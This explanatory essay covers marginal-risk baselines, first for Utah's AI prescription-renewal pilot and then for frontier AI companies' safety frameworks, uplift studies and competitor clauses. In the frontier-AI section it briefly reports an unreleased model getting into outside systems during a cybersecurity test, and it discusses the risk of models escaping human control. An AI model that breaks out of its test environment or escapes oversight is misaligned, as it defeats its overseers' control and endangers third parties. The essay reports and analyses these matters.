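The agreement set out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would review each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would review each one afterwards. From then on, doctors would check only 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later extended the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals, and the office's approval, before it moves to the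 second phase.

After seven months, a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites figures that journalists obtained from the state, which show that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the 250 required for each group of medicines, at most two groups can have left the first phase by then. The original term ended in October 2026, and the office said that any extension would require a decision. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November, so the state has probably extended the term.

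### What the 91% and 97% figures measure

In May the state published a data sheet on the first five months. Some accounts of it say doctors agreed with the AI 91% of the time and others say 97%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

When the AI recommended a renewal, the first doctor to review it agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. The 97% is the share of recommendations that at least one of the two doctors considered appropriate. The percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare work out as follows:

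| Result | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this appropriate | 19 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure overstates doctors' agreement with the AI because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore only raise the score. If the second doctor had been exactly as strict as the first and had reviewed every recommendation, that doctor would have questioned 9 in every 100, including only 3 of the 9 the first doctor questioned. Together, they would have questioned 15 in 100. The 91% figure is the better measure of how often one doctor agrees with the AI.

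All the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. The percentages probably cover only requests that reached a clinical decision. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of the 2,317 requests made by September, that would be nearly 1,700 renewals, almost three times as many as it completed.

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. By the calculation used earlier for Waymo's fatal crashes, zero adverse events in 600 renewals is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 200. That assumes Doctronic heard about every adverse event, but the agreement requires it to report only those "of which Participant becomes aware". Doctors were also reviewing the renewals first, so the results reflect the AI and the doctors together.

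### Ideal practice or actual practice

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. The board argued that every refill calls for "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a dose may need adjusting, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the treatment may have stopped working. Without such checks, patients could stay on the wrong medicine for months or years. Other doctors' groups had similar concerns. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack proper physician oversight.

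The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection only for the first phase because, as the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) pointed out, human review becomes occasional in later phases.

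The memorandum of 6 May addresses the narrower question of whether the AI should have to see a patient's full electronic health record before renewing a prescription. The office concedes that the record would help. Surescripts can show that a patient has been collecting a drug, but not that their kidneys are failing, that they have become pregnant or that a hospital doctor told them to stop taking it.

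The office then argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without this information too. Emergency doctors may rely on Surescripts or on what the patient remembers. Telehealth doctors often have no earlier records. In ordinary clinics, a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, although the office admits national data on this are limited. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring full records would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

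The board compares the AI with what a doctor ought to do, while the office compares it with what doctors and pharmacists often do. British road law has a similar gap between the careful and competent driver and the average one. The board's standard is a duty that every doctor owes, even if many are too busy to fulfil it. But a patient who can't use the AI won't necessarily get a careful doctor instead. Many would go to a telehealth service or a hurried clinic that has no more information about them than the AI has.

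The office acknowledges a serious weakness in its own comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, which partly makes up for the missing record. Doctronic's service is for long-term illness, where the record matters most because the decision depends on how kidney function, blood pressure or mood has changed.

The memorandum sets out three options:

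- Require either the full record or a free video appointment with a doctor.
- Recommend both to patients, and record the reasons of those who decline.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

The office chose the second option. A strict requirement would shut out some of the people the pilot is meant to help, and by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also reasoned that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most.

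That second reason is doubtful. The memorandum's examples of useful laboratory results include kidney function for patients on metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list. It also proposes that patients have current test results on file before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. These precautions are sensible, but they show the list still contained drugs for which the missing information could be dangerous. The office also recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and has since removed it.

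### Patients who would have gone without

Doctronic's case rests largely on comparing AI renewal with no renewal. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicine as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. The office cites the same estimate of deaths and says that any safety analysis must count the harm that easier access prevents.

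This non-deployment baseline could justify an AI system that is worse than a good doctor. In an invented example, a careful doctor's renewals harm 3 patients in 10,000, the AI's harm 6, and letting the prescription lapse harms 40. If every user would otherwise have seen a careful doctor, the AI doubles the harm. If every user would have gone without, it prevents 34 harms in 10,000. The share of users who must otherwise have gone without for the AI to break even is:

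(AI rate − doctor's rate) ÷ (lapse rate − doctor's rate) = (6 − 3) ÷ (40 − 3) ≈ 8%

The answer depends heavily on the assumed harm of a lapse. That harm could be lower because some patients would get an emergency refill from a pharmacist or miss only a few days of medication. If a lapse harmed 10 in 10,000 patients instead of 40, about 43% of users would have to be people who would otherwise have gone without a renewal.

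Nobody has published that share for Doctronic's users. The figure for Utah adults without a primary care provider isn't a good substitute, because everyone who uses the service has already found someone to prescribe the drug at least once. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges it doesn't know how users differ from other patients. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

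A cheap and easy service could also draw patients away from doctors they would otherwise have seen. Nonalgorithmic gives the price of a renewal as $4, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39. The agreement limits this effect by capping the number of refills before a patient must see a clinician. The state could measure the effect by asking each user what they would have done without the service and checking a sample of the answers against pharmacy records.

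### What agreement with a doctor cannot prove

The reviewing doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on metformin has worsening kidney function and doesn't know it. The AI recommends renewal, the doctor reads the same interview and approves, and the case counts as agreement. So the 91% agreement rate doesn't show whether the AI needs the full record. The other 9% of cases are better evidence, because in those the first doctor asked for something the AI hadn't collected.

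High agreement is also easy to achieve when most requests are routine. If the doctors who called the AI overly cautious would have approved those renewals, a program that approved every request would have matched the first doctor in about 75 of 100 cases. The AI matched in 85, so it clearly does better than automatic approval, but by less than the published percentages suggest.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Because doctors don't always agree, this is a fairer test than expecting 100% agreement, but it counts a trivial disagreement the same as a fatal one. Doctronic did rate the risk in cases where its system and the doctors disagreed, and found nothing above "minor-to-moderate". Those cases would not include mistakes that both the AI and the doctor missed.

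Before the pilot, Doctronic had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, which helped persuade the state to go ahead, according to Medical Economics (2026). But the main diagnoses matched in only 81%. Either many of the differing diagnoses called for the same treatment, or the researchers defined a match loosely. Urgent care also involves new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-term illness has changed.

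Agreement with the reviewing doctors is even less informative if the company tunes the system to match them, because the system will then agree with them more often whether or not they are right. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overly cautious.

### A trial that separates the doctor, the AI and the two together

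In the first phase, every patient gets an AI recommendation and a doctor's review. In the third phase, most get the AI alone. The pilot doesn't randomly assign any patients to a doctor working without the AI, so it can't show whether the AI does better than a doctor alone.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) describes a trial that can compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. The software produces a recommendation for every case, but the researchers randomly choose the cases in which the human decision-maker sees it. Cases without a visible recommendation show how people perform alone, and the others show how they perform with the AI. The researchers estimate how the AI would perform alone from its recommendations in both groups.

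They applied this to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received advice based on a risk score about whether to demand cash bail from people awaiting trial. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake, because it depends on what that person would have done if released without bail.

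Random assignment gets around part of this problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number *N* would behave well if released. Judges working alone release 600 of these, and judges who see the score release 620. The numbers of people who faced bail unnecessarily are then:

judge alone: *N* − 600

judge with the score: *N* − 620

Using the score spared 20 people, whatever *N* is. For the AI alone, the answer is usually a range, because judges never released some of the people it would have released.

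In the trial, the score did not make the judges' bail decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judges. This shows why a regulator should test each arrangement separately: adding a human reviewer to an AI, or an AI to a human, doesn't guarantee better decisions than either makes alone. The result doesn't show that Doctronic's system would do worse than doctors, because a risk score based on age and criminal history is a much simpler tool.

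Utah could run a similar trial by hiding the AI's recommendation from doctors in a random half of cases and then following all the patients for several months. It would also have to decide in advance how much extra harm it would tolerate, as MASAI did with its margin. But everyone in the trial would have asked for a renewal and received a decision, so to measure the harm from lapses, the state would need another group, such as patients in counties where the service starts later.

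### Harms that would not have happened without the AI

Even if a trial found that the AI harmed fewer patients, it would not show whether they were the same patients a doctor would have harmed. Suppose doctors' renewals harm 10 patients in 10,000 and the AI's harm 8. The AI might spare two of the 10 and harm nobody new, or it might spare five and harm three whom a doctor would have protected. Lehner and Yeo call harms like those three "counterfactual misses", meaning harms that would not have occurred without the AI.

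The five patients who were spared matter just as much as the three who were harmed, even though nobody can name them. Some people would give the three harms extra weight because those patients had protection and lost it, and many people think causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. But if a regulator counted each new harm double, the three would outweigh the five, and it would reject the AI, leaving two more people in every 10,000 to come to harm.

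A better reason to give counterfactual misses special attention is that software repeats its mistakes, as Waymo's cars did with school buses. A regulator can investigate every such miss and restrict the drug involved without counting the harm twice.

Which harms count as counterfactual misses also depends on the baseline. Suppose the AI renews metformin for the patient with failing kidneys. A doctor with the full record would have stopped the drug, so any resulting harm is a counterfactual miss by that standard. It is not one compared with actual practice, because a doctor working through a queue would have renewed the drug too. If the patient would have run out of metformin without the AI, the harm is again due to the AI, but the patient might have suffered from untreated diabetes instead.

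A randomised trial compares totals between groups, so it can't identify the patients who were harmed after the AI renewed a prescription that a doctor would have refused. The state could find some of them by having a doctor with the full records decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's answers. If the doctor refuses a renewal that the AI approved and the patient later comes to harm, using a doctor instead would probably have prevented the harm.

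### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answer

These methods depend on someone eventually finding out which patients were harmed. For many renewals nobody will, because a slightly wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug, for example, may contribute to a stroke ten years later. *MARIA* (2025) is a framework for assessing marginal risk in such cases, where the correct answers aren't known. It compares the new system directly with the one it would replace, under three headings: predictability, capability and "interaction dominance".

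Evaluators could test the AI's predictability by submitting the same patient's details several times in different words. If it renews the prescription one time and refuses another, one of those decisions must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Evaluators could test capability by inventing patients with a planted problem, such as two drugs that are dangerous together, and counting how often the AI and the doctors notice it. To test how the AI and the doctors interact, they could show each the other's decision and reasons, and see which more often finds a real mistake.

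Such tests are inexpensive, put no patients at risk, and could have been done before the pilot began. They can show that the AI is inconsistent in cases that doctors handle consistently, or that it catches drug interactions that tired doctors miss.

These tests can't measure how many people either system harms. A program that approved every request would be perfectly predictable, and an AI that argues well could talk a doctor out of a correct decision. If the doctors and the AI lack the same laboratory result, comparing them won't expose the error. The outcome also depends on which doctors the evaluators recruit. The AI might beat doctors clearing a queue at the end of a shift on every test but lose to the careful doctors the medical board has in mind.

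## Frontier AI companies: risk compared with a world that already has AI

A hospital can eventually count at least some of the patients an AI system harms, but companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have to judge the risk of disasters that have never happened, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. These companies often ask how much a model adds to the risk from what people could already do, rather than estimating the total risk. The answer depends on whether "already" includes what people could do with other AI models. If it does, the baseline rises each time a company releases a more dangerous model.

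### Why companies estimate added risk

Failure records help nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident, but AI developers have no such records. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reported in 2025 that developers mostly describe risks in words. The numbers they do give often come from expert opinion. Many of the feared disasters also depend on people trying to cause them, and past accidents are little help in predicting what such people will do.

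Companies avoid part of the problem by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe how these thresholds largely replace the risk limits other industries use. A company can test whether a model has reached a threshold without knowing how likely a disaster is. It can also test whether the model makes a dangerous task easier without knowing how many people will attempt it.

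Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk usually works well for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. It helps less with the risk of people losing control of an AI system, because a world without AI has no such risk to subtract. They also recommend stating the increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

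### How an uplift study works

Researchers call the extra help a model gives its "uplift". They can measure it much as they would test a drug:

1. They recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, such as novices with some basic science training.
2. They randomly assign each person a set of tools. One group might have only the internet, and another the internet plus the new model.
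3. Everyone attempts the same task in the same amount of time. The task is a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one.
4. Experts grade the results without knowing which tools each person had.
5. The researchers subtract one group's score from the other's to get the uplift.

In a hypothetical study, a company gives one group a new model and each of four other groups a different set of tools. Half of the people with the new model complete the task.

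| Tools in the comparison group | Share who complete the task | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, no AI | 20% | 30 points |
| Internet and an open model that anyone can download | 35% | 15 points |
| Internet and the company's last model | 42% | 8 points |
| Internet and a competitor's best model | 47% | 3 points |

The company could truthfully report any of these four figures. The new model makes novices two and a half times as likely to succeed as they would be in a world without AI, but barely more likely than they would be with the competitor's model.

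Whether a study detects uplift also depends on its size. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 30-point uplift would run from about 12 to 48 points, so the researchers could be confident that the model helps. For the 3-point uplift, the interval would run from about −17 to 23 points. They would need about 4,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small. A company that uses its competitor's model as the baseline will therefore usually find no significant uplift, even when there is some. It could guard against this by setting a margin in advance, as the MASAI researchers did.

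Uplift studies have other limits. Volunteers working for an afternoon may not behave like attackers who have months to prepare, and the harmless substitute task may leave out the hardest step. A group without AI is also becoming difficult to create, because search engines now show AI-written answers and people who normally rely on chatbots may be out of practice without them.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

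*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two kinds of comparison. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the invented study, the uplift is 30 points over the internet alone and 3 points over the competitor's model. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

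A "pre-AI" baseline can mean different things. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws, has a threshold for biological and chemical weapons that depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for novel weapons that makes the comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, so Anthropic's baseline includes some help from chatbots that OpenAI's leaves out.

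The post-AI baseline seems the natural choice for a decision about a single release. It is a non-deployment baseline because it compares risk with what people could do if the company did not deploy this model. A problem arises when every company uses this baseline for every release.

Suppose each new model raises the total risk by 5% over the level before its release, and everyone considers 5% acceptable. After twenty releases:

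1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

After twenty releases, total risk is 165% higher than at the start, although no company reported an increase of more than 5%. It had already doubled by the fifteenth release. Five companies that each released a model every three months would reach twenty releases in one year. The twentieth release adds about two and a half times as much risk as the first, because 5% of a larger total is a larger amount. This is a practical reason to follow Koessler and colleagues' advice about percentages.

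A stricter limit on each release wouldn't necessarily help, because a company could split one large improvement into two small ones. Forty releases that each raised the risk by 2.5% would multiply it by about 2.69.

A new AI model may add no risk, and some may reduce it by helping defenders find security flaws before attackers do. But comparing each model only with the one before it doesn't show whether total risk has risen or fallen. The Frontier Model Forum calls a gradual rise in total risk "risk creep", which could also happen with medical software such as Transpara. On the railways, a new train usually replaces an old one, so requiring it to be "at least as good" keeps total risk from rising. The same rule doesn't guarantee this for AI, because old models often stay in use alongside new ones.

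### What the companies' policies say

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that thirteen organisations had published frontier safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company and date of the wording | What it compares | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own risk, given the risks from other developers' systems | Can help justify going ahead, if the company explains its reasoning |
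| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | The company may lower the recommended security level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a disaster could happen without "this particular model" | The model does not count as a critical risk if it could |
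| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open models | Only the added capability counts |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Only the added help counts; existing tools might include other AI models |

OpenAI introduced its clause in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Its announcement listed four conditions for lowering its requirements. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, then judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

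The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but whichever developer is least careful can still influence the standard. If one company abandoned its safeguards, every company with a similar clause could consider lowering its own to just above that company's level.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. It was still using the framework on 1 September. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the framework because the model, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected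 systems without step-by-step human guidance. That description does not depend on what rival models can do.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the company's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The February 2026 rewrite removed language describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

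Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if others did less. The new policy starts from weaker commitments for future models, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change didn't remove any safeguards already in use. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when it can do so at similar cost.

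The current version, from July 2026, requires Anthropic to discuss the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to justify going ahead, it must also publish what it knows about its competitors, how that affected its decision, the benefits, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report. These rules make it harder to hide rising total risk behind small increases, but they don't set a level at which Anthropic must stop.

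Meta's wording has its own logical problem. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would be a critical risk by Meta's definition, because an attacker could use the other to cause the same disaster. Yet the two releases together might have made that disaster possible for the first time. Williams and colleagues give a similar example from asbestos law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

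### The European code and the California law

The EU AI Act has separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Williams and colleagues read the Code as allowing comparison with open models for security, which covers threats such as theft. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company may use a competitor as its baseline for safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping with weapons.

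California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model outputs if substantially similar information is already publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This is close to a pre-AI baseline for information, because a company can cite a textbook or a website but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer.

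The scope of the exclusion could still change over time. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the next developer could cite it. People could also disagree about what counts as "substantially similar". For example, facts scattered across fifty papers are public, but a novice may be unable to use them until a model puts them in order.

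### When lower safeguards would leave total risk unchanged

OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk is hard to check. According to Williams and colleagues, a company has to establish that the other model is equally dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching those weaker safeguards would add little to overall risk.

Companies find the first step hard even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling out another threshold, for AI that automates AI research, was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. A company judging a competitor has to rely on public statements and tests from outside, so it may mistake advertising for capability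 or overlook safeguards the competitor keeps secret.

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three things that would have to be true for the total to stay the same:

- Attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They doubt that all three conditions usually hold. Attackers may use a famous model because they have never heard of the more dangerous one, or because a downloadable model needs equipment and skills they lack. They think the third condition is unlikely to hold, since one model may be good at planning and another at writing code.

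Accidents are different because they depend on how many people use each model. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards gives seriously harmful medical advice to 1 user in a million, and one with strong safeguards to 1 in 10 million. A small company has 10 million users and weak safeguards, while a large one has 100 million users and strong safeguards. Each harms 10 people. If the large company lowers its safeguards to match, its chatbot is no worse than its competitor's, but it harms 100 people, and the total rises from 20 to 110.

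The case for this baseline is also weak when the risk is loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double the chance for one model alone. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models could interact and make each other more dangerous.

### How much one company's safeguards achieve

The companies' argument is still serious. If a competitor offers the same dangerous help without safeguards, one company's caution may inconvenience its customers and stop almost nobody from getting that help. Google DeepMind says certain safeguards have much less social value if the rest of the industry doesn't adopt them. Anthropic says that if careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Safeguards can also add substantial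 computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

An invented example shows when the argument works. Two companies have equally capable models, but only one has safeguards. Of 100 would-be attackers, 50 try each model. The safeguards stop all 50 who try the protected model, but 45 of them then try the other one.

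| Safeguards | Attackers who get help |
|---|---|
| Neither company | 100 |
| One company | 95 |
| Both companies | 0 |

A company's safeguards stop 95 attackers if its rival also has safeguards, but only 5 if its rival has none. A company that would accept the cost to stop 20 attackers, but not to stop 5, would keep its safeguards only while its rival did the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to cooperate alone.

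In a stag hunt, good evidence that others are cooperating can be enough reason to cooperate. This supports Anthropic's promises to match competitors who have strong safeguards, and it makes independent checks of those safeguards valuable. But a company that wrongly believes its rival lacks safeguards will drop its own, giving the rival a real reason to do the same. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect others to.

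Promises to keep safeguards may not be enough if a company can win customers by dropping them while its rival keeps them. Each company then has a reason to drop its safeguards whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma, so they probably need an outside authority to enforce them. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Critics of marginal risk also object that if every developer counts only the risk it adds to everyone else's, most of the total risk can go uncounted. Suppose three companies each have a 50% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to decide humanity's future. The first such system built decides that future, and it has a 20% chance of being disastrous.

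| Companies in the race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 17.5% |

Each of the three companies can correctly say that its withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.5 percentage points. If all three stopped, the whole 17.5% risk would disappear, but their separate contributions add up to only 7.5 points, so no company counts the other 10 as its own. By the same reasoning, a laboratory with poor security could keep working on dangerous viruses because another laboratory was just as careless. Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes compare laboratories in this way, but under strict government oversight.

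Defenders reply that developers justify their work by the belief that it makes a good outcome more likely, not by claiming that it adds only a little risk. In this example, the third company's entry would lower the total risk from 15% to about 13% if its system had only a 5% chance of being disastrous, because that system might arrive before a more dangerous competitor. Its entry would lower the total only if its system's chance of being disastrous were below about 11%, little more than half that of the others.

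This defence depends on the company being right about its own risk. A company that estimated its risk at 5% when the actual figure was 20% would raise the total to 17.5%. The calculation also assumes that the company's entry doesn't make other developers hurry. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which at least makes the argument public. But every developer has an incentive to believe that it is more careful than the others.

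Admitting that a promise depends on competitors also has some merit. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under its old policy. They thought the exception for competitors would have encouraged the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They were at first rather negative about the 2026 rewrite, but came to prefer it on balance because of its public risk reports. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

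### Fixed baselines and absolute caps

A fixed baseline would make a gradual rise visible. If regulators capped total risk at 50% above its level at the start of the twenty releases, then under the 5% assumption the eighth release would bring the increase to about 48%, and the ninth would exceed the cap. Companies could still report the change from the latest model, but they couldn't use it to reset the baseline.

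The Frontier Model Forum objects that a baseline fixed in, for example, 2023 could hold back careful companies while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is the competition problem again, and a fixed baseline solves it only if every company has to follow it. The Forum also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. That problem seems manageable, because analysts could update the baseline for changes such as better laboratory equipment while still leaving out newer AI models.

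The forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough information for others to check. This would stop a race to weaken safeguards, but risk could still rise because the same safeguards can leave more danger when the model is more capable.

An absolute cap would limit total risk directly, as British regulators do for a nuclear plant. But absolute risk is hard to estimate, which is why companies turned to marginal risk. If experts' estimates of a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a cap of 1 in 1,000 won't settle whether to release it. As with Germany's railway limit, separate caps would let risk add up across companies, so regulators would have to divide one allowance among them all. A limit on the risk added per year, across all developers, would at least remove the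 advantage of adding risk in many small steps.

Companies could also be required to argue that a model is safe enough, without proving an exact probability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI regards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term goal, and it was still writing the framework. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. A reviewer could accept a competitor's model as evidence of what attackers can already do, but would still have to decide whether the total risk was acceptable.

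Alaga and Chen propose more modest steps for companies to take now. They want developers to state whether they are using a pre-AI or post-AI baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Reporting both baselines would take little extra work once a company had run a study with both comparison groups. Reducing total risk later would be much harder, because nobody can recall the copies of an open model, even though a company can withdraw a model from its own servers.
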